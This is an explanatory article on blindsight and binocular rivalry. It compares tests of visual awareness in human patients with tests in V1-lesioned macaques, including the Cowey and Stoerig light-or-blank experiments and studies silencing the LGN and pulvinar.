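# Blindsight and binocular rivalry in monkeys: extending human tests of visual consciousness to another species

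## What are blindsight and binocular rivalry, and why test them in monkeys?

Blindsight is the ability of some people with brain damage to respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The damage is in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cerebral cortex. Binocular rivalry occurs in people with healthy brains. When each eye looks at a different picture, the viewer's perception alternates between them, although neither picture changes. Neuroscientists study both effects because each separates what the visual system processes from what a person reports experiencing. They have also studied both in macaque monkeys, which cannot describe what they see.

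Both effects allow a human contrast, which is a comparison of two conditions that differ in what people report experiencing while the stimulus, or the person's performance, stays as equal as possible. Suppose an experimenter flashes the same very faint light a hundred times. A volunteer says "I saw it" after about half of the flashes and "I saw nothing" after the rest. Because the light was the same every time, it cannot explain any difference in brain activity between the two sets of trials, and that difference may have something to do with seeing. But the experimenter can sort the trials only by the volunteer's answers, and without them there would be no two sets to compare.

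### From the eye to the cortex

V1 in each hemisphere of the brain receives signals from the opposite side of the visual scene, as divided by the point a person is looking at. It forms a map in which neighbouring points of the scene activate neighbouring patches of cortex. A person who loses part of V1 therefore goes blind in the matching part of the visual field, called the affected field, on the side opposite the damage.

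| Station | What it does |
|---|---|
| Retina | Turns light into nerve signals at the back of the eye |
| Lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) | Relays signals from the retina to V1, keeping the two eyes' signals apart |
| V1 | Analyses small patches of the scene, such as the tilt of an edge, and brings the two eyes' signals together |
| V2 | Takes V1's output, works on contours and passes signals to later areas |
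| V4 | Processes shape and colour |
| MT (also called V5) | Processes motion |
| Inferotemporal cortex | Responds to complex patterns and whole objects, including faces |
| Superior colliculus | Helps to turn the eyes and head towards events; lies in the midbrain |
| Pulvinar | Relays signals from the colliculus and the retina to visual areas beyond V1 |

The first seven entries are the main route. The last two are part of a side route, which runs from the retina through the superior colliculus and the pulvinar to the later visual areas without passing through V1. Lawrence Weiskrantz, the Oxford psychologist who coined the word blindsight, pointed out in *Blindsight revisited* (1996) that the smaller routes out of the retina together contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. A second route around V1 comes from LGN cells that survive its loss and connect directly to V2, V4 and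 MT. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes a brain-imaging analysis of 17 patients with V1 damage in which every patient with blindsight still had intact connections from the LGN to MT. Signals from the affected field can therefore still reach much of the visual cortex, which makes it less surprising that they can guide behaviour.

### Blindsight in patients

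The first patient researchers tested at length was a man known as D.B. In 1973 surgeons removed a malformed knot of blood vessels from the back of his right hemisphere. The operation took out tissue to a depth of about six centimetres, probably including most of V1 on that side, and left him blind in the left half of his visual field (Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz, 2007, *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*).

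Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed lights in that half and asked D.B. to look at where he guessed each light had been. His eye movements matched the positions only weakly. When he pointed with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. D.B. had assumed his guesses were random, and Scientific American describes him as astonished by the results.

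The discovery depended on the kind of test. In a forced-choice task, a stimulus appears on every trial and the subject must say where or what it is, guessing if necessary. With two options, guessing alone gives 50% correct. In a yes-no task, some trials are blank and the subject must say whether a stimulus appeared. The standard clinical test of the visual field is close to a yes-no task, since the patient presses a button on noticing a light. By that test, D.B. was blind on the left.

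A yes-no answer depends on both sensitivity, which is how well the person's responses separate stimulus from no stimulus, and the criterion, which is how strong the internal evidence must be before the person says yes. Someone with fair sensitivity and a very strict criterion will say no to almost everything and look blind. Strictness matters much less in a forced-choice task, where "nothing" is not allowed as an answer. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, therefore measured one patient's sensitivity separately from his criterion, using the same stimulus in yes-no and forced-choice tasks. His sensitivity was significantly higher in the forced-choice task, which was not true of people with normal vision, so a strict criterion cannot fully explain his blindsight.

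Neither task, however, records what the patient experienced on a given trial. Weiskrantz therefore added commentary keys, which a subject presses to report whether he saw a stimulus, separately from answering what or where it was. He used them with a second much-studied patient, G.Y., who had lost V1 in his left hemisphere in a road accident at the age of eight. A spot moved across G.Y.'s affected field in one of two directions. G.Y. pressed one of two keys to give the direction, then one of two others to report whether he had had any experience, however slight.

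When the experimenters lowered the contrast between the spot and its background, G.Y. reported awareness on a much smaller share of trials but went on naming the direction correctly. At speeds below about 15 degrees of visual angle per second, he reported no awareness and still did well. These results let us compare, in one human, the same judgement made equally well with and without reported awareness. The comparison is not perfect, because the spots G.Y. was aware of were faster or stood out more.

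In a brain-imaging study, G.Y. said that he did not see or sense anything but "knew" that something had moved, and in which direction, so his reports on the "aware" trials did not describe ordinary sight. Researchers therefore divide blindsight into two types. In type 1, patients discriminate stimuli successfully but report no awareness of them. In type 2, patients also succeed but report some feeling that something happened, usually while denying that it was like seeing.

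These labels fit particular test results better than they fit particular people, as a later experiment with D.B. illustrates. Trevethan and colleagues showed him a small, faint patch of stripes in one of two time intervals. He had to say which interval contained it, and then press "aware" if he had experienced anything at all. With the patch in his affected field, he was right 87% of the time and pressed "aware" on 80% of trials. He described the experience as "feeling as if a finger is pointing through the screen" and denied that it was visual. In his normal field, he could not detect the same patch at all. When the experimenters mixed trials from the two fields in random order, his accuracy in the affected field fell only to 84%, but he now reported no awareness. His result had changed from type 2 to type 1 even though the patch was the same. A commentary key records a person's judgement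 about their experience, rather than the experience itself, and that judgement can shift with the setting.

Other patients also fall between the two types. All eight in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* reported experiencing something in the affected field at least occasionally. Four did so on more than a tenth of trials, making remarks such as "I could sense there was movement". Researchers still disagree about whether type 1 blindsight is unconscious or is faint vision that patients decline to call seeing.

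### Binocular rivalry in people with normal vision

Researchers can produce binocular rivalry in an undamaged brain by showing each eye a different picture, usually with a set of mirrors called a stereoscope. If the left eye is shown a house and the right eye a face, viewers usually see the house for a moment, then the face, then the house again, rather than a blend of the two. This alternation continues for as long as they keep looking. The period when an image is visible is called its dominance, and the period when it has vanished is called its suppression. Viewers often fail to notice even large changes to a suppressed image if the changes are gradual.

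Each phase usually lasts a few seconds. Viewers see neither image cleanly during the brief transitions between phases. Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025), in *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry*, collected descriptions of these transitions from 41 observers, who looked at gratings, pictures and moving dots. Some saw a patchwork of the two images, while others saw one image laid transparently over the other or spreading across it like a wave. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 20 kinds, none of which can be recorded when observers have only two buttons, one for "left image" and one for "right image".

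The phases also vary irregularly in length, and viewers cannot predict how long the next one will last. Most phase lengths cluster around a peak, with a long tail of longer phases. Researchers usually describe this shape with a gamma distribution, in which the probability of a phase of length *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1)·e^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it in time. Alais and Parker, in *Binocular rivalry produced by temporal frequency differences*, note that another skewed curve, the log-normal, fits slightly better. Average phase length also differs from person to person, and these differences are stable.

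Trying to keep one image in view helps little. In *Double dissociation of the effects of volitional control on perceptual selection*, Bressler, Noah and colleagues (2026) showed eleven people a left-tilted grating in one eye and a right-tilted grating in the other for a minute at a time. When people watched passively, each grating dominated for about 2.1 seconds on average. When they tried to hold one grating in view, its share of the viewing time rose from 49% to 55% for the left-tilted grating and from 51% to 54% for the right-tilted one. Neither increase was statistically significant. *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* reviews work by Meng and Tong in which observers had much more success holding one view of the Necker cube, an ambiguous line drawing that seems to flip in depth.

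The limit is not absolute, since Bressler and colleagues also used a pair of horseshoe-shaped patterns that viewers can see in four different ways, and trying to favour one view of these had a strong effect. But with simple pairs of images, rivalry lets researchers compare different perceptions in humans while the light entering the eyes stays the same. The viewer has little control over which image appears next, and nobody can work out from the pictures which one is visible at a given second, so the viewer has to report it.

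### Why researchers turned to monkeys, and what stands in the way

Patients with blindsight are hard to study. Weiskrantz notes that when strokes, accidents or tumours damage human V1, the damage almost always spreads into neighbouring areas, which may themselves be needed for blindsight. He thinks this is probably the main reason only a minority of patients with V1 damage show the effect. Some critics have suspected that the damage is instead incomplete, and that small surviving islands of V1 produce the effect. In a monkey, surgeons can choose where to make the lesion and check afterwards what they removed. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, used brain scans to guide the removal of part of the right V1 in two macaques. They tested both animals before the operation and again about three weeks after it, a comparison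 that doctors can hardly ever make in a patient.

Monkeys are useful for studying binocular rivalry because researchers can lower a fine electrode into V1, V4 or the inferotemporal cortex and record a single neuron while the animal looks at the rival images. The scanners used on human volunteers detect changes in blood flow, which reflect the activity of very many cells at once.

Both advantages depend on monkeys seeing much as people do. Rhesus macaques perform very much like humans on basic tests of vision, and the two species share the main route and the side route described above. Methods have also passed in both directions between human and animal research. According to *Roots of blindsight* (2004), the forced-choice methods that uncovered blindsight in patients paralleled those of animal studies, which had already shown that monkeys without V1 keep some vision.

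The obstacle to testing monkeys is getting them to report what they experience. An experimenter can ask D.B. to guess, and can tell him to press a key if he felt anything at all, but a monkey understands neither instruction. It learns what to do from which responses earn a reward. In one of Sepe and colleagues' tasks, for example, a monkey earned a drink if it began an eye movement within a second of a dot appearing, reached the dot within a fifth of a second of leaving the centre of the screen, and held its gaze there. The monkey could earn the drink by looking at the dot, without telling the experimenter what it saw.

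LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, trace this worry to the nineteenth-century physiologist David Ferrier, who warned that a rabbit's cry when someone pinches its foot might be only a reflex, with no true sense of pain. Blindsight makes the worry much more pressing for vision. D.B. pointed accurately at lights he said he could not see, so a monkey's accurate reach for a light does not prove that the monkey sees it as people normally do.

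The natural remedy is to give the monkey something like a commentary key, a second response that lets it classify the light as well as locate it. But the monkey has to learn that response through reward too, and the experimenter decides what to reward. A monkey trained to press a panel whenever the screen is blank may learn to press when it sees nothing, or it may learn to press whenever the usual kind of light is missing, even if it sees something else.

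## What can monkeys still do after V1 is removed, and how do they compare with human patients?

*Roots of blindsight* recounts that in the late nineteenth century, evidence from the physiologist Hermann Munk and others suggested that humans lose all sight without V1 and that monkeys probably do too. Opinion shifted from the middle of the twentieth century, when experiments showed that monkeys keep some spatial and pattern vision even after surgeons remove V1 from both hemispheres.

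In the 1960s Alan Cowey studied monkeys with smaller lesions and found that the affected field was not completely blind. The monkeys' sensitivity to light there kept improving over several months of testing, and the affected field slowly shrank, although vision stayed poorest at its centre. These changes occurred only with sustained practice.

The tests that revealed D.B.'s blindsight came after this animal work. Cowey and Petra Stoerig later applied ideas from the human research to monkeys with V1 lesions. To find out whether the monkeys had blindsight too, they let the animals classify a light as a blank trial.

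### Helen

The best known of the early animals is Helen, a rhesus macaque from Weiskrantz's laboratory who had lost almost all of V1 on both sides. *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (Humphrey, 1974) describes eight years of work with her, during which she regained effective but limited visually guided behaviour. For the first four years, Nicholas Humphrey worked with her mainly in a cage. He came to think the cage was a bad place to study recovery, because Helen learned to find her way around only after he began taking her outside.

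Even then, Helen could navigate but could not recognise faces or food, according to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*. Humphrey described this as a permanent loss of "focal" vision, which people use to examine and identify things, while "ambient" vision, which they use to locate things and move among them, remained intact. He thought Helen had kept her ambient vision all along but had not expressed it at first. If so, a monkey that looks blind a few weeks after surgery may have visual abilities that it has not yet had a reason to use.

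Helen was only one animal, and removing "almost all" of her V1 may have left a fragment intact. She also had no normal half of the visual field to compare with the blind one. Most later researchers therefore removed V1 on one side only, so each monkey could serve as its own comparison.

### Recovery and practice

In these later studies, researchers mostly measured saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another, and rewarded monkeys for looking from a central spot to a target. Charles Mohler and Robert Wurtz reported in 1977 that monkeys with V1 lesions at first failed to look at spots of light in the affected field but recovered with weeks of practice. Monkeys that had also lost the superior colliculus did not recover. In *The role of striate cortex in the guidance of eye movements*, Segraves, Goldberg and colleagues (1987) likewise found that monkeys with V1 lesions on one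 side made quite accurate saccades to stationary targets in the affected field.

Performance also depends heavily on how the experimenter runs the trial. In 1995, Tirin Moore and colleagues compared two versions of the task that used the same targets. In one, the central spot disappeared when the target came on, and monkeys with V1 lesions looked at targets in the affected field. In the other, the central spot stayed on and the target appeared at an unpredictable moment, and the monkeys tended to keep staring at the centre.

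This resembles the difference between forced-choice and yes-no tasks in patients. When the central spot disappears, the monkey can tell that a target is there and only has to find out where. But Sepe and colleagues point out that switching off the spot also releases neurons in the superior colliculus from inhibition, which makes any eye movement easier to start. The monkeys may have needed this help to move their eyes, rather than a cue that a target was present, and that explanation doesn't depend on what they experience.

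The clearest figures on recovery come from a 2008 study of two Japanese macaques by Masatoshi Yoshida and colleagues, summarised in *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* (Yoshida, Hafed and Isa, 2017). Before surgeons removed the left V1, both monkeys looked at the correct target on more than 95% of trials. Just after the operation, they were close to chance when choosing between two positions in the affected field. They then improved to above 90% correct, and their performance stabilised about eight weeks after the operation.

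"Recovery" here means success with targets that stand out strongly. In the 2017 experiment, targets could appear in four places, so guessing would give 25% correct. On a contrast scale from 0 to 1, one monkey reached 62.5% correct at a contrast of about 0.1 in the normal field but needed about 0.6 in the affected field. Her sensitivity was still badly reduced seven months after the operation.

Sepe and colleagues tested two monkeys at an earlier stage, three to four weeks after surgery, on both versions of the task. They focused on target positions in the affected field where the monkeys had been almost perfect before the lesion but now made no correct saccades when the central spot stayed on. The table gives the median share of trials that ended in each way after the lesion. A miss means the monkey never moved its eyes, and a misdirected saccade is one that set off at least 15 degrees away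 from the target's direction.

| Outcome | Monkey 1, spot stays on | Monkey 1, spot disappears | Monkey 2, spot stays on | Monkey 2, spot disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 88.6% | 38.3% | 90.9% | 50.9% |
| Misdirected saccade | 10.0% | 47.7% | 7.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct saccade | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

The cue therefore made the monkeys move their eyes, but it did not make those movements accurate. Some of the movements may not have been responses to the target. On blank trials, when no target appeared, both monkeys moved their eyes more often than they had before the lesion (from 3.2% to 6.8% of trials in one and from 0.7% to 7.5% in the other), and they tended to look towards the edge of the affected field. They may have been checking whether a target was there. Sepe and colleagues could not measure how often this happened with the disappearing spot, because that version of the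 task had no blank trials.

The change between the fourth week and the eighth may come from practice, with the brain learning to make better use of weak signals or to send them by other routes. It probably isn't a simple return of signals to the areas next to V1. *Visually Driven Activation in Macaque Areas V2 and V3 without Input* (Schmid, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2009) reports scans of macaques taken between one and 22 months after V1 lesions. Responses in the parts of V2 and V3 that had lost their V1 input were about 70% weaker than before the operation, and they did not change systematically over the months. These were different animals doing different things, so we cannot match the two timelines exactly.

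### Beyond looking at dots

Several studies suggest that monkeys with V1 lesions have more than a reflex learned over months of earning drinks by looking at dots. In *Residual Attention Guidance in Blindsight Monkeys Watching Complex Natural Scenes*, Yoshida, Itti and colleagues (2012) recorded where monkeys with V1 lesions on one side looked as they watched natural scenes. They then used a computer model to calculate how much each part of a scene stood out from its surroundings in brightness, colour, motion and edge orientation.

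The monkeys did not distribute their gaze normally, but conspicuous things still attracted it. Motion, brightness and colour continued to influence where they looked, while edge orientation lost almost all its influence, as one might expect without V1. The researchers confirmed with simpler laboratory stimuli that the monkeys were still sensitive to colour.

Monkeys can also use a cue to direct their responses in the affected field. In the 2017 experiment by Yoshida, Hafed and Isa, an arrow at the centre of the screen pointed to the correct side on 80% of trials. Both monkeys made faster correct saccades on those trials than on the others, and one was also more accurate in the affected field. G.Y. had shown a similar benefit in an earlier experiment with arrows. In other work, the same monkeys could remember the position of a target in the affected field for up to two seconds. In *Visual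 instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, the animals learned to associate a signal in the affected field with reward, and the signal then helped them learn where a hidden target area was.

### Stray light and spared cortex

All of these findings could have a dull explanation. Light scatters inside the eye, so a bright spot in the affected field might throw a faint glow onto parts of the retina that still connect to working V1. The monkey or patient would then be using ordinary vision. Campion, Latto and Smith raised this possibility in 1983, along with two others, in an article whose title lists them: *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?*

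The best test of the first possibility uses the eye's natural blind spot, the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the retina has no light-sensitive cells. A person can detect a small light shone entirely onto the disc only if some of it scatters onto the surrounding retina. Weiskrantz describes patients who could not detect a light at all on the disc but reliably detected it on the surrounding retina, within the affected field. Scatter would have been about the same in both places, so it cannot account for the difference.

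Yoshida and colleagues used a version of this test on their two monkeys in 2008. They placed targets in the natural blind spot on the normal side. Stray light was most likely to help there, because the surrounding retina feeds an intact V1, yet the monkeys could not make correct saccades to the targets. It is therefore very unlikely that they relied on stray light in the affected field, where it would have been much less useful.

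Researchers cannot rule out spared cortex from the blind spot alone, so they have to examine the brain. Weiskrantz argued that surviving islands of V1 could not explain residual vision in monkeys, because it also occurs after confirmed complete removal. The one-sided lesions in the later studies are usually incomplete, though. Surgeons often leave the part of V1 that serves the centre of gaze, so researchers place their targets further out. They can also map each animal's vision to find places where it is unexpectedly intact. In *Contribution of the Pulvinar and Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, by Takakuwa, Isa and colleagues, one monkey had normal sensitivity at two positions that the lesion should have affected, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

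The remaining possibility, near-threshold vision, again involves the subject's criterion. A 2015 study of lesioned monkeys examined it using signal detection methods.

### Which pathways carry the signals?

If neither stray light nor spared V1 explains the monkeys' performance, the signals must bypass V1. Researchers have tried to find the route by temporarily switching off one brain structure at a time in monkeys that have already recovered. They usually inject muscimol, a drug that silences neurons near the injection site for a few hours.

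In *Blindsight depends on the lateral geniculate nucleus* (2010), Michael Schmid and his colleagues used an injection to silence the LGN in monkeys with V1 lesions. Before the injection, high-contrast stimuli in the affected part of the visual field activated V2, V3, V4 and MT, and the monkeys located them correctly. *Lamination, Borders, and Thalamic Projections of the Primary Visual Cortex* summarises the result: when the LGN on the side of the lesion was silenced, both the brain responses and the detection disappeared. This suggested that the signals reached these areas directly from the LGN.

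Tadashi Isa's laboratory in Japan found evidence for the other route, through the superior colliculus and the pulvinar. Muscimol in the pulvinar impaired saccades into the affected field, but some of the drug might have leaked into the nearby LGN. For a more selective test, the researchers injected the pulvinar with a virus that travels back along nerve fibres to the cells they came from, and injected a second virus into the colliculus. Only cells that had taken up both viruses could produce a toxin that blocks their signals, and they did so only while the monkey was receiving the antibiotic doxycycline. About ten days after the doses began, the monkeys' saccades to some targets in the affected field became slower and less accurate. The effect was moderate, but it came from blocking the link between the colliculus and the pulvinar.

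Because these experiments used different animals, lesions and tasks, Takakuwa and colleagues silenced both structures in the same two monkeys during the same saccade task. They also silenced them on the undamaged side of the brain to see what each structure contributes when V1 is intact. The table sums the two monkeys' results, counting each target position once per session.

| Structure silenced | Targets tested in | Sessions with impaired saccades | Target positions impaired |
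|---|---|---|---|
| LGN, damaged side | Affected field | 11 of 11 | 81 of 155 |
| Pulvinar, damaged side | Affected field | 11 of 14 | 132 of 194 |
| LGN, undamaged side | Normal field | 8 of 10 | 35 of 150 |
| Pulvinar, undamaged side | Normal field | 3 of 11 | 4 of 165 |

Both structures matter after a V1 lesion. Silencing the pulvinar barely affected saccades into the normal field but disrupted most of those into the affected field. The monkeys had apparently come to depend on a route that they hardly needed for this task before the lesion. Later visual areas show a similar change. *The posterior parietal cortex contributes to visuomotor processing for saccades*, which studied three macaques about six months after surgery, reports that parietal cortex in both hemispheres contributes to saccades into the affected field.

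Lesion size may help explain why Schmid's monkeys seemed to rely so completely on the LGN. His lesions were limited to the grey matter of part of V1, which probably left most of the LGN alive. Isa's group removed more tissue, including some white matter, and ran the virus experiment 33 months after surgery in one monkey and 98 months after in the other. By the end, only 34% and 18% of the LGN cells thought to connect directly to MT had survived in these two animals.

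Human evidence favours the LGN. Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection between hMT+ and the lateral geniculate*, scanned 14 patients with V1 damage while showing them moving stimuli. Only the patients with blindsight had an intact functional connection between the LGN and the human equivalent of MT, and the researchers found no such pattern for the pulvinar. But this does not show that the two species use different routes, because the tasks differed. The patients watched motion, which MT is specialised to process, while Isa's monkeys moved their eyes to stationary dots, the kind of task the colliculus handles.

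### How monkeys and patients compare

Surgical lesions in monkeys are more predictable than strokes in people, but the damage differs less than one might expect. Bertini, Pietrelli and colleagues (2018), in *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, tested twelve people who were blind in all or part of the right visual field. Some had damage only in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. In others it reached the temporal, parietal or even frontal lobe, and six had also lost part of the pulvinar. The lesions made by Isa's group also extend beyond V1, into part of V2 and some white matter. The group regards this as an advantage, because patients such as G.Y. have extensive damage too.

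Age at the time of the lesion matters in monkeys. Macaques that lost V1 on one side at two months old had more residual vision as adults than macaques that lost it in adulthood. Takakuwa, Isa and colleagues (2022) also note in *Protocol for making an animal model of “blindsight” in macaque monkeys* that young animals tend to recover faster. Comparisons between monkeys that lost V1 as adults and G.Y., who was injured at eight, should take this into account. Weiskrantz thought age was probably important in people too, but that the human evidence was limited.

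Practice may be the largest difference between monkeys and patients. Under the 2022 protocol, monkeys learn the saccade task for about four weeks before surgery and work for two or three hours a day. Each monkey completed around 9,000 trials in the arrow experiment alone. Bertini and colleagues gave each patient 180 trials in each of four tasks, which is a lot for someone who feels they are only guessing. Most patients also get no training in using the affected field. Sepe and colleagues describe recent work in which people tested soon after a stroke could still discriminate some motion in the affected field, an ability largely absent in patients who had gone untrained for longer. Training also worked faster when it began early. Monkeys may keep and improve their residual vision partly because the experiments keep them using it.

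Monkeys and patients are harder to compare on moving targets. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* describes the Riddoch phenomenon, in which patients detect movement in the affected field but not stationary things. G.Y. is known mainly for judging motion. Monkeys do well with stationary targets, but in a 1963 experiment by Weiskrantz they could not tell which way gratings in the affected field were moving. Motion did, however, attract the gaze of the monkeys that viewed natural scenes. *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* notes that human results also conflict, with some patients able to judge the direction of gratings or moving dots and others not. Studies of both species have mixed two different tasks, detecting motion and judging its direction.

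Most patients with V1 damage show no blindsight when tested, whereas the monkeys in published studies nearly always recover. All twelve of Bertini and colleagues' patients performed at chance when detecting a white dot, telling circles from squares, and judging the sex or expression of faces. This contrast comes partly from how researchers choose their subjects. The parietal study, for instance, began its main experiments only once the monkeys were above 80% correct.

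A patient can also fail one test and pass another. G.Y. was at chance when a patch of light appeared and faded gradually, but almost perfect when the researchers made the change slightly more abrupt. An unseen stimulus can also affect a patient who performs at chance. Bertini and colleagues asked their patients to respond to striped patches in the normal field while faces appeared in the affected field. The six patients with an intact pulvinar responded in 589 milliseconds on average when the unseen face was fearful, compared with 621 when it was neutral. The six with pulvinar damage were no faster with fearful faces. So a trained monkey is best compared with a patient like D.B. or G.Y., whom researchers tested for years with stimuli that suited him, rather than with the average stroke patient.

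Even that comparison does not show which type of blindsight the monkeys have. Isa's review, as summarised by his institute, ASHBi (2021), suggests that they resemble type 2 patients, who have some feeling that something is there. It bases this on the monkeys' ability to remember, learn from and direct attention to targets in the affected field. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that such abilities need a feeling, and G.Y. could judge slow movement without reporting one.

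## How did lesioned monkeys come to classify a light as a blank trial?

Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tried to find out what lesioned monkeys see by giving them a way to report that no light had appeared. Their paper *Blindsight in monkeys* (1995) compares two tasks. In the localisation task, a light came on in every trial and the monkey had to touch the place where it had been. In the light-or-blank task, some trials had no light, and on those trials the monkey had to touch a square instead. The monkeys accurately located lights in the affected field in the first task, but in the second they responded to those lights by touching the square, as if the trial were blank.

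### The localisation task

The three lesioned macaques had each lost V1 in one hemisphere and worked at a touch-sensitive screen. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes a trial for a monkey with a lesion on the left, whose affected field is therefore on the right. The monkey started by pressing a square in the centre of the screen. A light then came on briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching that corner. Having just touched the centre, the monkey was probably looking near it when the light appeared, which would put the two right-hand corners in its affected field.

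Monkeys with normal vision learned this quickly. The lesioned monkeys were also right more than 90% of the time, even when the light was on the right, in their affected field. Guessing would have been correct about half the time for those lights, rather than the 25% expected from guessing among all four corners. Every trial had a light and the monkeys could see the left-hand corners normally, so when nothing appeared on the left, they could have guessed between the two right-hand corners.

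Lesioned monkeys behave as if they rule out the normal field in this way. In a later experiment, researchers added a few unexpected blank trials to a localisation task that offered no "blank" response. The monkeys often did nothing on these trials. When they touched the screen, they almost always chose a position in the affected field.

In the localisation task, a monkey has to touch one of the corners to get a drink, so the task forces a response, as the instruction to guess did for D.B.

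### Adding a square for "no light"

According to Weiskrantz, the researchers first trained the monkeys on the light-or-blank task in the normal field alone. Trials with and without a light came in random order. The monkey had to touch the light's position if one appeared, and a large outlined square if none did. The square was always on the screen, on the normal side, where the monkey could see it. After this training, the researchers presented lights in the affected field to find out which response the monkey would choose.

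| What happened on the trial | Correct response | Monkey with normal vision | Monkey without left V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the left | Touch the light's position | Touched the position | Touched the position |
| Light on the right | Touch the light's position | Touched the position | Touched the square |
| No light | Touch the square | Touched the square | Touched the square |

The lesioned monkeys hardly ever touched the position of a light in the affected field during this task. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, describe correct responses to these lights as "virtually absent".

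Allen-Hermanson is puzzled about why the monkeys stopped locating the lights if they could do so without seeing them. They had already shown that they could locate such lights, and touching the right position would still have earned them a drink. They touched the square instead, which was the wrong answer and earned them nothing.

He conjectures that trying to judge whether a light was present suppressed the monkey's ability to locate it. An arm can make only one movement at a time, so if the monkey consciously sees nothing while unconscious vision directs its hand to the right, the conscious judgement may control the movement. This would fit the behaviour of patients, who usually have to be coaxed into guessing. A simpler possibility is that the monkey had learned to touch the square whenever it saw no light, and touched it on these trials because it did not see the light.

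Cowey and Stoerig concluded that their monkeys had blindsight "rather than degraded vision". A rough calculation, which Yoshida and Isa apply to their own monkeys, shows why the result seems strange for vision that is merely poor. If the monkey's brain registers which right-hand corner lit up on a share *p* of trials, and the monkey guesses between the two corners on the rest, its score will be *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so a score of 90% means that *p* is 80%. If the affected field were simply dim, the monkey should have touched about 80% of the affected-field lights in the light-or-blank task, but it touched almost none. The calculation assumes that the monkey was as willing to act on a weak signal in one task as in the other, an assumption critics have questioned.

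### Later versions of the test

In the earliest experiments, most of the lights in the light-or-blank task appeared in the normal field, so a monkey might have neglected the right side of the screen just because few lights appeared there. Cowey and Stoerig later spread the lights more evenly between the two sides, and the monkeys still treated affected-field lights as blanks. In a 1997 review, *Blindsight in man and monkey*, Stoerig and Cowey interpreted these responses as evidence of "phenomenal blindness", meaning that the monkeys had no visual experience of the lights. Allen-Hermanson also cites the review for the finding that lesioned monkeys could not recognise fruit or model snakes in the affected field. Monkeys have strong reasons to notice both, so they are unlikely to have seen them clearly and failed to respond.

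Researchers then gave people the same tests. *Aware or unaware* (2002), by Stoerig, Zontanou and Cowey, compares a monkey with four men who had cortical blindness. Yoshida and Isa report that human subjects, like the monkeys, could locate targets in one task that they failed to report in the other, where they could answer "blank". This result supports Cowey and Stoerig's reading of the monkeys, because researchers can ask a man what he experienced when he answered "blank". It shows that someone with blindsight can produce this pattern, but it cannot rule out other causes.

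*Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events* (2012) retested the original three monkeys and added a fourth, which had normal vision at first and later became hemianopic, or blind in half of the visual field. This time the targets were high-contrast striped patches, which the researchers already knew the monkeys could easily detect and locate in the affected field. With rare exceptions, the monkeys still touched the square when a patch appeared in that field, even a moving one.

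The researchers also measured response times. The monkeys were slower to touch the square after a patch in the affected field than after a true blank, although the movement was the same. So the two kinds of trial affected the monkeys differently, even though they gave the same answer to both.

The localisation task with unexpected blanks produced a matching result, with the monkeys taking longer to touch a position when no light had appeared than when responding to a light in the affected field. In both experiments they were slower when their answer was wrong. Some information about the light evidently still affected their behaviour when they touched the square.

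Researchers have since adapted the method for mice. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, mice whose left V1 had been removed ran towards targets to earn a reward. On some trials a target on the right appeared alone, and on others it appeared with a central target that let the mouse opt out. A mouse with blindsight should run to the centre when it can opt out and to the right when it cannot. It should also run to the right less often on blank trials, which have no target. The researchers describe the behaviour as "blindsight-like". Like Cowey and Stoerig's experiment, theirs compares what an animal does with and without an alternative to the target.

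### From touching the square to not seeing the light

The argument that the monkeys have blindsight can be set out in seven steps.

1. In the localisation task, the monkey touches the correct position when a light appears in the affected field. Its brain must therefore have information about where the light was.
2. In the light-or-blank task, the monkey touches lights in the normal field and touches the square when there is no light. It has therefore learned to use the square for "no light".
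3. When a light appears in the affected field during the light-or-blank task, the monkey touches the square.
4. The monkey therefore classifies that light as no light.
5. If a monkey classifies a light as no light, it does not see the light.
6. If the monkey does not see affected-field lights in the light-or-blank task, it does not see them in the localisation task either.
7. In the localisation task, the monkey therefore locates lights that it does not see, which is blindsight.

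The behaviour is well established. The argument also depends on assumptions about what the square means to the monkey, how the monkey's classification relates to its experience, and whether that experience is the same in both tasks.

The monkeys learned to use the square while lights were appearing only in the normal field, so they might have learned to touch it whenever there was no light on the left. They would then touch the square when a light appeared on the right, even if they saw the light. As a check on this, monkeys with normal vision touched lights on the right and used the square only for blank trials. Allen-Hermanson argues that it would be better to train each monkey with lights on both sides before surgery, so that it learns that the square means no light anywhere, and then test the same animal afterwards. The fourth monkey in the 2012 experiment came closest to this, since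 it had normal vision at first.

Even if the square does mean "no light", the monkey may be aware of something. The 2012 paper suggests that the monkeys knew something had happened in the affected field but did not perceive it as a light. If so, they resemble patients with type 2 blindsight, who report feeling something but not seeing it. A monkey with such a feeling might well touch the square, because the feeling was nothing like the lights it had learned to touch.

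However, the slower responses show only that the light had an effect, not that the monkey was aware of it. Unconscious signals from the affected field could have started to draw the monkey's hand to the right and delayed its movement towards the square. This kind of conflict, which Allen-Hermanson describes, would slow the hand even if the monkey felt nothing.

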